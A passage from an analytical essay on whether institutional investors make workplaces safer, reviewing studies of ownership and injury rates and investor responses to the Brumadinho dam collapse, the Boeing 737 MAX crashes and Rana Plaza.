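The evidence on patience comes mainly from violations of the law. Li and Raghunandan (2019), in *Institutional ownership and non-financial misconduct*, a preliminary draft, studied penalties that 47 federal agencies imposed on 1,360 large American companies between 2004 and 2015. In an average year, 26.4% of the companies had at least one violation. The researchers compared each company with itself over time and estimated that the chance of a violation fell by 0.0605 percentage points for each extra point of institutional ownership. Between a company with 35.4% institutional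 ownership and one with 99.7%, the difference is

$$(99.7 - 35.4) \times 0.0605 \approx 3.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

or about 15% of the average risk.

Li and Raghunandan then split institutions at the median churn ratio. The patient half, with lower churn, accounted for most of the link. Patient ownership was also associated with fewer environmental violations, although institutional ownership as a whole was not.

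The fines were too small to explain why owners would care. The median fine was $47,548, or 0.001% of the company's yearly sales. Owners may have worried more about lawsuits or harm to the company's reputation, and companies did tend to have lower market valuations after a penalty.

The link between patient investors and fewer violations came mostly from labour violations, which include underpaying workers as well as endangering them, so it is unclear how much of the link concerns safety. The data also include only violations that regulators found, so a company can look better because inspectors came less often. Li and Raghunandan had no natural experiment for these years, and another change at a company, such as new managers, could have both attracted patient investors and reduced violations.

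Employment lawsuits, which do not depend on safety inspectors, follow a similar pattern. Rayfield and Unsal's *Institutional monitoring and litigation risk* found that companies with more institutional ownership faced fewer of these lawsuits, and that long-term investors were more effective at reducing mistreatment of employees. However, the lawsuits cover many complaints besides unsafe work.

### Whether independent boards help

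Most investors never see a company's safety budget, but they elect the directors who oversee the managers who set it. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on their boards. Guo and Wang compared companies that had to replace directors with those that already complied.

Guo and Wang's study covers 377 companies from 1996 to 2008, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. A board-independence rule forced 88 of them, with nearly 1,600 workplaces, to change their boards. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health*, Guo and Wang report that injuries at those workplaces fell, relative to the other companies, by 9% of the average rate. The chance of an OSHA violation fell by 17% of its average. The companies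 also spent more on safety and became more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it.

The gains were concentrated in companies where long-term, employee-friendly institutions held an above-median share. Guo and Wang suggest that these owners may have expected safety to raise the long-term value of their shares, or may have cared about employees for other reasons. Either way, the rule seems to have helped most where shareholders wanted safer workplaces, since independent directors depend on shareholders for their seats.

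By contrast, the conference paper *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety* (2022) used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate governance law from the same wave of reforms, and found that injuries increased at companies that moved to independent boards. These companies also became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. Outside directors may know little about the company's plants and judge managers by company earnings instead. Until someone explains why the two studies disagree, the board reforms are weak evidence for either side.

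### Pressure that leads to more injuries

Stock market analysts publish forecasts of companies' profits, and a company's share price tends to fall if its profits fall short. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?* describes research by Caskey and Ozel, who found that injury rates were 10% to 15% higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecasts than at those that beat them comfortably or missed them completely. They concluded that managers close to the target had increased employees' workloads and cut spending on things like training and preventive maintenance.

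This resembles the research cuts Bushee found at companies with many fast-trading owners. If managers take risks with workers because they fear investors will sell, owners who stay through a bad quarter should make workplaces safer. This prediction fits Li and Raghunandan's result, but it depends on patient owners not creating a different kind of pressure.

Some institutional owners seem to make workplaces more dangerous. In *Institutional Investor Activism and Employee Safety*, Shi, Xia and Meyer-Doyle (2022) used data on individual workplaces to study companies that institutional investors had targeted with activist campaigns. Injuries and illnesses increased after the campaigns, and the increase was larger when the activist investor or the company's board was not politically liberal.

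By contrast, *Hedge Fund Interventions and Target Firms' Labor Practices* (2023) found that companies cut staff after hedge funds intervened, but that a data vendor's ratings of their training, health and safety practices improved. The two studies cover different sets of campaigns, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But the ratings could improve even if the remaining staff were doing more work and getting hurt more often.

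Large owners can also make workplaces less safe by working together. Among 1,316 American companies, workplace safety violations were more common when the large institutional shareholders were based close to one another. Investors in the same city can coordinate more easily, which gives them more power over managers. Those managers may then favour efficiency over employees. The strength of the link depended on the size of the stakes held by the company's employees, its chief executive and socially responsible funds.

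This does not conflict with what Chung and colleagues found about nearby investors. The investors they studied were close to the company's workplaces, where they could learn about conditions, whereas being close to other investors makes it easier to put pressure on managers for any purpose.

Patient owners are not always good for workers either. Falato, Kim and von Wachter (2022) found that jobs and pay fell when institutional ownership became more concentrated, and that the losses were greater under dedicated and activist shareholders. Shareholders' returns rose but workers' productivity did not, so the owners seem to have gained at the workers' expense. The study did not measure injuries, but it found harm from dedicated owners, the type that Chung and colleagues linked to safer workplaces.

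Owners can affect safety indirectly, for example by asking a company to borrow money and pay it out to them. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that when a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the following year were higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. These effects are larger than earlier estimates of how much OSHA penalties or unions reduce injuries. Long-term shareholders may help, since companies with more of them tended to pay out less cash.

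### What could reconcile the findings

Four of these studies express their results as a percentage of the average injury rate. The last column of the table applies those percentages to a plant with 400 workers and 12 injuries a year.

| What happens to the company | Change in injuries | Cases a year at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| It has to adopt an independent board (Guo and Wang) | −9% | 1.1 fewer |
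| Its debt rises by one standard deviation (Cohn and Wardlaw) | +5.6% | 0.7 more |
| Its owners' distraction rises by one standard deviation (Chowdhury and colleagues) | +11% | 1.3 more |
| It just meets or narrowly beats profit forecasts (Caskey and Ozel) | +10% to 15% | 1.2 to 1.8 more |

One injury a year is hard to notice at a single plant, but American manufacturers reported 304,200 cases in 2025, and 10% of those is about 30,000.

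The studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. The favourable ones mostly compare companies by who owns their shares. Shi and colleagues studied what happened after investors made demands, and activist investors often demand lower costs. A company with many institutional owners can therefore be safer than others, yet become more dangerous when one of those owners campaigns for higher profits.

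An owner's goals seem to matter at least as much as how long it stays invested. The political leanings of activist investors affected injuries, much as the politics of pension funds affected emissions. A long horizon may strengthen whatever financial motive an owner already has. An investor who plans to stay for ten years gains more than a short-term investor from a safety programme, but also from a permanent cut in wages. Wanting safer workplaces may not be enough, since the responsible funds that Heath and colleagues studied had no detectable effect on safety.

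An owner's financial interest in safety also depends on who pays for injuries. Suppose a $25,000 machine guard would prevent one injury. In a state where that injury would cost the company $40,000 in compensation and higher premiums, any owner who stays long enough to benefit should want the guard. If the injury would cost the company only $10,000 in another state, a patient owner who cares only about money should refuse the guard, because the injured worker bears most of the loss. This fits Caskey and Ozel's finding that profit targets had less effect on injuries in states where an injury added more to a company's compensation costs. The effect was also weaker at companies with many government contracts, which can require safety standards.

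Unions seem to limit the damage owners can do. Profit targets were less strongly linked to injuries in highly unionised industries, and concentrated ownership led to fewer job losses there. The new independent boards made less difference to safety where unions were strong, perhaps because unions had already secured the obvious improvements.

But Chung and colleagues found the opposite pattern for institutional ownership, which was more strongly linked to low injury rates where more workers belonged to unions. Unions may help investors, for example by giving them honest reports of hazards. Or unionised workplaces may be more dangerous to begin with, and so have more injuries to prevent. None of these studies tested which explanation is right.

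The evidence on injuries mildly supports the idea that attentive, patient owners improve safety, but clearly weighs against the idea that any large shareholder does. Most of this evidence is observational. In the Lloyd's Register Foundation review, which covered company leaders rather than owners, only one of the 80 studies was a randomised trial.

### Why injury rates reveal little about disasters

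On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP's injury rates had improved significantly before the explosion. A panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety, according to CBS News.

Process safety concerns the integrity of a plant and its systems. EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* reports that the panel defined it as preventing leaks, excessive pressure, corrosion, metal fatigue and similar failures. Everyday injuries have different causes. Gloves and handrails prevent cuts and falls but not pipe corrosion, so a refinery can have careful workers and failing equipment at the same time.

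Similarly, *What Directors Get Wrong About Workplace Safety* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Deepwater Horizon rig had gone seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work when it exploded and killed 11 people. Ordinary workplace deaths also do not follow the injury rate closely. Martin, who runs the National Safety Council, an American safety charity, notes that the recordable injury rate fell from 3.3 to 2.4 between 2013 and 2023, while the rate of preventable deaths barely changed, from 2.9 to 3 per 100,000 workers.

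Nor does a long period without a disaster prove much. Suppose a well-run refinery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year and a badly run one has a 1 in 100 chance. The probability of getting through ten years without an explosion is

$$0.999^{10} \approx 99\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$$

respectively. An investor who sees ten quiet years has learned almost nothing about which refinery it owns. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that quiet years can even add to the danger, because controls deteriorate and "people can forget to be afraid".

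Researchers face the same difficulty. If 1,000 plants averaged 12 injuries each a year, and a change in ownership cut injuries by 9%, there would be 1,080 fewer injuries a year, while chance alone would typically move the total of 12,000 by only about 110. If each plant also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding each year, and the new owners cut this risk by 9% too, the expected number of explosions over ten years would fall from 10 to 9.1, but chance alone would typically move the actual number by about 3. The researchers would easily detect the fall in injuries but almost certainly miss the fall in explosions.

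Owners who reduce everyday injuries may also make disasters less likely. Caskey and Ozel linked profit targets to cuts in training and preventive maintenance, and poor maintenance can cause both a crushed hand and a burst pipe. An owner who relieves the pressure for quick profits may therefore reduce both risks. But nobody has shown this with data on disasters, and BP's experience shows that a company can reduce everyday injuries while neglecting the risk of disaster.

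Patience may also be less useful against disasters. An investor who holds the well-run refinery for 20 years has only a 2% chance of owning it when it explodes. The precautions are still worth paying for if the expected loss is large enough, but the owner and managers will probably never see proof that they worked, which makes the precautions easy to cut. An investor with shares in 1,000 such refineries should expect an explosion at one of them about once a year, however long it keeps its shares. An investor may therefore learn more about rare disasters by owning many companies than by owning one for a long time.

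Investors who want to prevent disasters need to ask about more than injury rates. Martin recommends that boards look at the share of potentially fatal hazards with proven controls, and how quickly the company fixes serious hazards it finds. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety and to adopt new measures of safety performance. If an owner demands only a lower injury rate, the company may achieve it by adding handrails or reporting fewer injuries while its pipes continue to corrode. Evidence on whether asking about more than injury rates helps prevent disasters has to come from individual cases, such as what investors did after a tailings dam collapsed.

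## What investors achieved after the Brumadinho dam collapse

On 25 January 2019, a tailings dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in south-eastern Brazil. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. According to the case study *Feijão Dam B-1 (Brazil, 2019)*, the break spread across 80% of the dam's face in about five seconds, and the mud it released reached 120 kilometres an hour. The collapse killed about 270 people, most of them workers at the mine.

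Mining companies raise a tailings dam in stages as the waste behind it builds up. The dam at Brumadinho was an upstream dam, usually the cheapest kind, in which each new stage rests partly on waste already in place. If that waste is loose and wet, it can suddenly behave like a liquid, and the wall above loses its support. In a downstream dam, each stage extends outwards over solid ground, which takes more material.

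Six days after the collapse, a group of investors publicly called for a global safety standard for tailings dams. The group, which became the Investor Mining and Tailings Safety Initiative, had two leaders, the Church of England Pensions Board and the Swedish public pension funds' Council on Ethics. By 2020 it had 112 members with more than $14 trillion in assets, according to a chapter by its organisers in *Towards Zero Harm* (Oberle, Brereton and Mihaylova, eds., 2020).

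These totals overstate the group's power because they count everything the members owned, not just their mining shares. The Pensions Board managed only £3.2 billion at the end of 2023, so nearly all the financial gain from safer dams would have gone to other investors. Financial self-interest therefore does not easily explain why the Board took the lead. It already had an ethical policy on mining, and the Church's investment bodies and the Swedish funds had excluded Vale from their portfolios. They used talks and public pressure on the rest of the industry.

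### Asking every company about every dam

Mining companies' annual reports mentioned tailings but rarely described individual dams, so investors could not tell which dams they partly owned. On 5 April 2019, the two leaders wrote to 683 listed companies and gave them 45 days to disclose every dam. Church Times' *Investors press for reforms by mining firms* (2019) reports that 96 investors supported the letter. The leaders later extended the request to 727 companies, including oil companies that might have tailings from tar sands.

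In the letter, investors asked 20 questions about each dam, including where it was, how high it was, how it was built, when it was last independently reviewed, and whether the company had complete engineering records. They also asked whether the company had formally analysed how a collapse would affect people and ecosystems downstream, and whether the dam had ever failed to be certified as stable or had "notable stability concerns", even if engineers had since dealt with them.

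Companies had to publish the answers on their own websites, with the approval of the chief executive or the chair of the board, which made it hard for either to claim later that they hadn't known about a dangerous dam. Companies also had to include dams they owned through subsidiaries and joint ventures, even if a partner ran the site. The investors had drafted the questions with help from engineers, four mining companies and the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), the trade body of the largest mining companies. This help probably made the questions easier to answer, but it gave the industry some say in what investors asked.

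Companies were not legally required to reply. The Church of England (2019) reported that 202 of the 655 companies then on the list had replied by mid-June. By March 2020, just under half had replied, and 152 of them confirmed that they had tailings dams. Those 152 made up about 83% of the listed mining industry by market value and included 45 of its 50 largest companies. Most of the companies that did not reply were therefore fairly small or had little to do with mining.

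In January 2020, the initiative published the answers in the Global Tailings Portal, a free public database it built with GRID-Arendal, a Norwegian environmental foundation. The first version covered 1,939 dams from 98 companies, according to the Church of England (2020). Anyone could now look up who owned a dam and how the company rated the harm that a collapse of the dam would cause.

### What the answers revealed about the dams

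Franks, Stringer and colleagues (2021), in *Tailings facility disclosures reveal stability risks*, analysed companies' answers about 1,743 dams. Three of the paper's nine authors helped run the investors' initiative. Companies reported a past or present stability problem at 10% of the dams. Among the 224 upstream dams still in use, the figure was 18.3%, or about 41 dams. That was twice the rate for active downstream dams and six times the rate for sites where companies dry the waste before stacking it.

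Upstream dams tend to be older, so problems have had more time to appear. But Franks and colleagues found that age, height, volume, earthquake risk, wind and rainfall could not account for the difference. It also persisted in countries with strong governance. Many engineers had come to believe that upstream dams can be safe if companies build them carefully in the right places. The answers suggest that companies often fail to meet those conditions in practice, though they do not refute the belief itself.

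The survey also found that for 29% of the dams, the owner had never formally studied what would happen downstream in a collapse, and for 15% it lacked complete engineering records. Most of these dams were no longer in use. Dams whose collapse would do the most damage were generally more likely to have had a stability problem, although companies are supposed to build them to higher standards.

These figures are not failure rates, because some of the reported problems were minor and a careful company may report more of them than a careless one. Suppose two companies each have 100 dams, 20 of which are unstable. One inspects them all and reports 20 problems, while the other inspects half and reports 10. The second company looks safer because it inspected fewer dams. An investor who punished companies for reporting problems would therefore encourage them not to inspect their dams.

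The survey missed much of the world's tailings because it did not cover abandoned, private or state-owned dams. The dams it covered accounted for roughly a third of global mineral production, with China, India and Chile poorly represented. Even so, it gave investors advance information about the risk of rare disasters, which injury rates cannot provide.

### Writing a standard with the industry

In March 2019, the ICMM, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the Principles for Responsible Investment set up the Global Tailings Review to write the standard that the investors had called for. Adam Matthews of the Pensions Board and John Howchin of the Swedish Council on Ethics represented the Principles, so the investors had a formal role equal to the industry's. A panel of seven experts under Bruno Oberle, a former Swiss environment official, drafted the standard.

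The review published the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management in August 2020. It contains 15 principles and 77 auditable requirements, according to Haripersad (2026) in *GISTM gaining traction*. A company classifies each dam by how much harm its collapse would do, from "low" to "extreme", regardless of how likely a collapse is. It then has to plan for the dam's whole life, including emergencies and closure, and consult the people who live nearby.

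To catch danger early, the standard requires the company to set warning levels for each dam and decide in advance what to do when a measurement passes one of them. If water pressure inside the wall rises above the lowest level, for instance, engineers might inspect it more often. At a higher level the mine might stop adding waste, and at the highest it would evacuate people downstream. This produces a record of near misses, which BP's falling injury rates did not provide before the Texas City explosion.

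Two of the seven experts, Hopkins and Kemp, later criticised the standard they had helped to write. Their book *Credibility Crisis* (2021) describes it as a step change that still falls short. According to the publisher's summary, the mining industry "largely got what it wanted". Emerman's review of the book, also titled *Credibility Crisis*, adds that the ICMM wrote the protocols for checking whether a dam meets the standard. The ICMM is an industry body, so it was deciding how strictly auditors should judge its own members.

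One advantage of the industry's involvement was that the standard applied to many of the world's largest mines as soon as it existed. The organisers had announced at the outset that the ICMM would make it a condition of membership. Investors working alone might have written stricter rules, but they would have had to persuade each company to accept them.

### The threat to vote against board chairs

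The initiative concentrated on companies outside the ICMM. In December 2020, it asked more than 300 mining companies to adopt the standard and say when they would. In January 2022, it published the names of 79 companies that had committed to the standard or were considering it, and 183 that had not confirmed they would adopt it. The Pensions Board announced that it would vote against the chair of any company in the second group in which it held shares, according to the Church of England's *Investor Action to Target Companies Not Implementing Global Industry Standard on Tailings* (2022). The Board encouraged other investors to do the same, and some members used the list to guide their votes in 2022 and 2023.

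The threat was public and personal, and it required no shareholder proposal. But a small fund's vote cannot remove a chair, and even a large fund's vote posed little risk to many of the companies on the list. Southern Copper, for example, belongs mostly to Grupo México, which was also on the list, and the Saudi state controls the Saudi Arabian Mining Company.

The table shows the status of 244 listed companies two years later, based on figures from the Church of England's *Over half the mining sector by market capitalisation now committed to using global standard* (2024).

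| Position in January 2024 | Companies | Share of market value |
|---|---|---|
| Committed, ICMM members | 24 | 38.2% |
| Committed, other companies | 53 | 13.6% |
| Considering the standard, or following a similar Canadian one | 36 | 12.7% |
| Reply expected soon | 5 | 0.4% |
| No formal reply, or following another standard | 126 | 35.1% |

The 77 committed companies made up just over half of the industry by value but less than a third by number. The ICMM's members had all committed in August 2020, when the standard came out. The investors' later campaign can therefore account for at most the other 53 companies, worth 13.6% of the industry, and some of these companies may have been responding to insurers or lenders.

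The Church described the 126 companies that had not committed as "smaller", which is true only compared with the ICMM's members. Their average value was about $5.0 billion, slightly more than the $4.6 billion average of the 53 non-members that adopted the standard. Size alone does not explain why some refused. Family or state control is a plausible reason, though nobody has tested it.

### How many dams meet the standard

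ICMM members had promised that their most dangerous dams, those classed as "extreme" or "very high", would meet the standard by August 2023, and all others by August 2025. Twenty-four members had reported on 238 dams in those two classes by January 2024.

ICMM members missed the final deadline by a wide margin. In August 2025, 67% of their 836 dams fully met the standard, according to CIM Magazine's *ICMM reports two thirds of tailings facilities now in full conformance*. The remaining third, about 276 dams, met it only in part. More than 80% of dams in the two classes where a collapse would do the most harm fully met the standard, compared with between 53% and 65% in the lower classes. The rest of the dams in the top two classes still fell short two years after their own deadline.

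The ICMM attributes the shortfall to a shortage of specialist engineers, missing records for old dams and the time it takes to plan for emergencies with local people. These reasons are plausible, and some of the dams may have fallen short because of paperwork rather than a weak wall, a difference the headline rate does not show.

It does not come from an independent inspector either. The investors and UNEP had planned a Global Tailings Management Institute to fill this gap. Under its scheme, a mining company signs up to the standard and agrees to let qualified outsiders audit its dams. The institute certifies the dams that pass and publishes the results. UNEP has suggested that signing up could also help a company get better insurance.

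In January 2022, UNEP and the Pensions Board announced that the institute would start work that year, but it did not open until January 2025. Its first chair was Mark Cutifani, a former chief executive of the mining company Anglo American, as *Global Tailings Management Institute introduces inaugural board of directors* reports. When it later appointed its first chief executive, Ed Toms, he still had to find auditors and recruit mining companies, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *Global tailings institute advances toward certification rollout with leadership changes*.

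In November 2026, nearly eight years after the collapse, the promised system of independent certification was still not running, and the institute was still writing the rules for its audits. It had planned a public workshop on its progress for 8 November but cancelled it six days beforehand without explanation. Fourteen campaign groups then published an open letter asking for a timetable and for proof that the institute was independent of the mining industry (Earthworks, *Civil Society Calls for Transparency and Independence in the Global Tailings Management Institute*, 2026).

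### Whether fewer dams have failed

The available counts show no fall in dam failures, but they would probably not show one yet even if the standard worked. World Mine Tailings Failures, a watchdog, compares significant failures with the amount the world mines. *No reduction in tailings dam failures over the past two decades* reports its finding of 0.09 failures per billion tonnes in both the 2000s and the 2010s. Adding the failures up to the end of 2021 brought the overall rate to

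$$\frac{35 \text{ failures}}{340 \text{ billion tonnes}} \approx 0.10 \text{ per billion tonnes}$$

These figures stop before the standard's deadlines, so they show that the problem persisted after Brumadinho but not whether the standard helps.

Several of the worst failures since then happened at dams over which the investors had little influence. In 2022, an old dam at Jagersfontein in South Africa collapsed and killed at least two people. In 2025, a dam failed at a Chinese state-owned copper mine in Zambia, and the spill cut off drinking water in Kitwe, a city of half a million people (Greenfield and Manda, 2026, *Dams Full Of Toxic Mining Waste, Dotted Around The World, Often Burst*). In August 2026, another South African dam collapsed at a chrome plant near Brits. *Slimes dam collapse raises safety and transparency issues anew* (Stoddard, 2026) reports that the dam was unregistered and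 had shown signs of trouble.

By January 2024, an unfinished global registry listed more than 14,000 tailings sites, according to the Church of England. The ICMM's 836 dams are less than 6% of these. If these dams would otherwise fail as often as the rest, and the standard prevented all their failures, the worldwide total would fall by less than 6%. One estimate puts minor failures at about 35 a year, so the standard would prevent about two a year, while the yearly number would typically vary by about six through chance alone.

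Death counts are even less useful, because one disaster can reverse the trend. *Mining industry fatality statistics* (Hopkins, 2023) shows this using the ICMM's published counts of workers killed at its members' sites. Members reported 360 deaths from 2012 to 2016, the first five years of the data, and 459 from 2018 to 2022, the last five. That is a 28% rise, but without the roughly 250 workers who died at Brumadinho, the later figure would be about 209, a 42% fall. The ICMM left Brumadinho out when it reported a downward trend.

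The trend has since reversed. Mining Weekly's *ICMM calls for reinforcement of risk prevention efforts as fatalities among members* (2026) notes that deaths reported by ICMM members have generally been rising since 2021, though they fell from 43 in 2024 to 39 in 2025. Most mining deaths have causes other than dam failures, such as vehicles and falling rock, so these totals are little evidence of whether dams have become more or less safe.

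Hopkins recommends counting warning signs instead. The ICMM could publish how many of its members' dams leak, overflow or pass a warning level each year. These events are common enough to reveal a trend, and investors could ask for the numbers now. Hopkins also noticed that the ICMM's safety reports for 2021 and 2022 no longer covered policies on tailings dams. In the oil and gas industry, he found some evidence that companies become less careful and major accidents return after about ten years. If mining follows the same pattern, the risk will be highest around 2029.

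### How much of the change was due to investors

On 29 January 2019, two days before the investors' public call, Vale announced that it would dismantle its upstream dams. Mining Monthly reported that this would take about three years and halt 40 million tonnes of production a year. Brazil banned upstream dams within a month of the collapse, as Chile had done in 1970 and Peru in 2014. These decisions dealt with the hazard directly, and the Brazilian ban applied to private companies as well as listed ones.

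The regional results also suggest that government pressure mattered. Mining Indaba reports that 83% of ICMM members' dams in South America fully met the standard, compared with 58% in North America and 47% in Europe. The same shareholders often own mines on all three continents, so their influence cannot easily explain such a large gap. Stricter laws and the memory of two Brazilian disasters are more likely reasons, although differences between the dams may also have contributed.

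Insurers had a stronger threat than investors' votes against the chair. In *Towards Zero Harm*, Günter Becker of the reinsurer Munich Re writes that banks and investors will generally not finance an uninsured mine. Insurers were already pulling back from mining after the Brazilian disasters, and some refused to cover dams when owners did not provide enough information. Becker argues that insurers should treat the new standard as a condition of cover. A company that ignored the Pensions Board's letter might still have had to collect much the same information for its insurer, although the insurer would have kept it private.

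Disclosure was the investors' clearest achievement. No government could have demanded it from companies worldwide, and the industry had never published a global list of its dams. The timing also suggests that the investors' letter prompted the disclosures, because companies began posting answers within weeks of it.

The investors' part in the standard is harder to judge. Bizcommunity points out that a report for the ICMM had made a similar recommendation in 2016, after an earlier Brazilian dam collapse, but no global standard followed for three years. In 2019, the ICMM helped start a review within two months of the investors' call, which suggests their pressure made a difference. But a disaster that killed 270 people might have made the industry act without them. The investors did secure a say in how the standard was written and, once it was finished, continued to press companies outside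 the ICMM.

### Why investors did not do this after Mariana

The earlier collapse happened in November 2015 near the town of Mariana, also in Minas Gerais. It killed 19 people and polluted a river for hundreds of kilometres down to the sea. The dam belonged to Samarco, a joint venture owned equally by Vale and BHP, another large mining company.

Adam Matthews recalled in an interview with Global Business Reports (*Adam Matthews*, 2021) that investors had held talks with BHP and Vale after the earlier collapse, but that the problem across the industry remained. Investors had treated that collapse as a failure by two companies. The talks may have achieved something at other dams, but they did not prevent a much deadlier collapse at Vale, which killed hundreds of people. This counts seriously against private engagement, the channel through which institutional owners are supposed to have most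 of their influence.

Investors also had little information to help them see a wider pattern. There was no public list of dams, so a fund could not find out how many similar ones it partly owned. Hopkins found no trace of the disaster's 19 deaths in the ICMM's industry statistics. Samarco was not an ICMM member, and the ICMM's rules did not require BHP to count deaths at a joint venture.

The Church of England published its policy on mining in 2017, with tailings dams as one of its concerns, and according to Matthews it had begun to prepare an approach to the whole industry before the Brumadinho collapse. The collapse made other investors willing to join. It killed 14 times as many people as the Mariana disaster and showed that a large, well-known company could suffer two such failures in just over three years. In June 2019, Matthews admitted that investors had paid "insufficient attention"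 to tailings and had in effect left other people to bear the risk.

The Church and Swedish pension funds had obligations stretching decades ahead in both 2015 and 2019, so patience does not explain the difference in their response. A long horizon gave them a reason to care about old dams, but it took a second disaster, and a few people who had already studied the problem, for them to demand information from the whole industry.

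## What investors achieved after the 737 MAX crashes, Rana Plaza and the Christchurch attack

The investors who asked mining companies about their dams could not legally force them to answer. After other disasters, investors have acted from both stronger and weaker positions. They sued Boeing's directors after the 737 MAX crashes, backed a contract that trade unions had negotiated with clothing brands after Rana Plaza, and wrote to social media companies after the Christchurch attack. At two of the social media companies, the founders could outvote them.

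### The suit against Boeing's directors

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the fleet, and Boeing put its losses at more than $20 billion.

Two public pension funds led a suit on Boeing's behalf against its directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. New York State's retirement fund held 1,186,627 of Boeing's 587 million shares, or 0.2%. The Fire and Police Pension Association of Colorado held 9,165, far too few to affect a vote, but the funds did not need votes to sue.

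The shareholders' legal theory comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case. Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to the board, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore a red flag. Even gross negligence is not enough. To proceed, shareholders must also show that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability, because otherwise the board decides whether the company should sue.

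The funds had unusually good evidence, including about 440,000 company documents. In September 2021, Zurn (2021), the judge in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, allowed both kinds of claim against the board to proceed. The funds alleged that no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and that the audit committee, which handled risk, never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the start of the plane's development until its grounding.

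The funds' lawyer later said the stronger claim was about the months between the two crashes. It would have been hard to prove that better oversight would have prevented the first crash, but the directors could have pressed to ground the aircraft before the second.

### What the funds won

The two sides announced a settlement in November 2021. The directors' insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million, the largest sum shareholders had won in a Delaware case of this kind. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), this was 43% of the directors' insurance cover but only about 1% of Boeing's losses. The directors admitted no wrongdoing and paid nothing themselves. One shareholder objected that a personal contribution from the directors would have been a better deterrent, and pointed out that the former chief executive had left with $62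 million.

The settlement money was worth little to the funds. After the lawyers received $18.3 million, Boeing kept about $219 million, and New York's 0.2% share of that was about $440,000. By then, the Boeing shares the fund still owned had lost more than $100 million since late 2018, based on figures from Chief Investment Officer, an investment magazine, though the pandemic had also hurt the price.

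However, this kind of suit eases the free-rider problem. The lawyers took their fee from the settlement, so every shareholder bore part of the cost.

In the Fire & Police Pension Association of Colorado's *Statements on Proposed Settlement of Boeing Lawsuit* (2021), the two funds put as much weight on the changes to Boeing's governance as on the money. Boeing agreed to:

- add a director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three such directors on the board
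- allow only independent directors on the board's Aerospace Safety Committee
- have its chief aerospace safety officer report to the full board at least twice a year
- appoint a neutral ombudsperson to whom employees who certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf could raise concerns in confidence
- write the separation of chair and chief executive into its bylaws
- keep considering safety when setting executives' pay
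- publish the safety improvements it had made since the crashes.

Boeing had made some of these changes before the settlement, such as creating the safety committee and having different people serve as chair and chief executive. The settlement made them harder to reverse, but only for a time. Boeing had to keep the ombudsperson programme for five years and the other measures for at least four. If those periods began with the court's final approval in March 2022, Boeing has been free to drop most of the measures since March 2026.

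### The door-plug failure

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel covering an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX 9 at about 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Boeing workers had opened the plug to repair nearby rivets and had not put back the four bolts that secured it. *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), from the US accident investigators at the NTSB, concluded that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate during the two years before the accident, almost exactly the period the settlement had been in force.

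The board had been doing what the settlement required. Zurn (2026) notes in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that directors discussed safety at every board meeting and that the safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Directors also received reports that workers were incorrectly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, a problem that stayed "steady" from 2021 to 2023 despite new training. The settlement ensured that directors heard about safety problems, but it did not require Boeing to reduce defects by any particular amount or to slow production until it did so.

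Three pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued over the door plug, and Zurn dismissed their case in August 2026. They argued that the reports to the board contained dozens of red flags. She found that many of these described ordinary business risks or problems unrelated to the missing bolts, and that the reports showed a board paying attention. The reporting that the earlier group of pension funds had demanded therefore helped protect directors from this lawsuit. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a law firm's commentary, advises boards to record how they respond to the risks they hear about.

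A *Caremark* suit can therefore push a board that ignores safety into monitoring it, but it puts little pressure on a board that monitors safety and fails to improve it. Investors also sued Boeing for overstating its commitment to safety before the MAX 9 blowout, but in July 2026 they lost the right to bring that case as a group (Reuters, *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*, 2026).

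Boeing's factories might have been worse without the reforms, and nobody has published a comparison that could settle whether the reforms helped. The American aviation regulator had much more direct power than the shareholders. It grounded 171 aircraft within hours of the blowout, capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month, and identified 97 alleged breaches of its rules by Boeing and the supplier that made the fuselage.

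### Rana Plaza and the Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing 1,134 garment workers and injuring about 2,600. Its factories supplied Western clothing brands, which did not own them. Investors therefore had to persuade the brands to put pressure on their suppliers.

Less than three weeks after the Rana Plaza collapse, unions and brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Under the Accord, independent engineers inspect the factories and publish their findings, and each factory must make repairs by a deadline. Brands must help ensure that their suppliers can afford the repairs and must stop buying from any that refuse to make them. If a brand breaks its promises, the unions can take it to binding arbitration.

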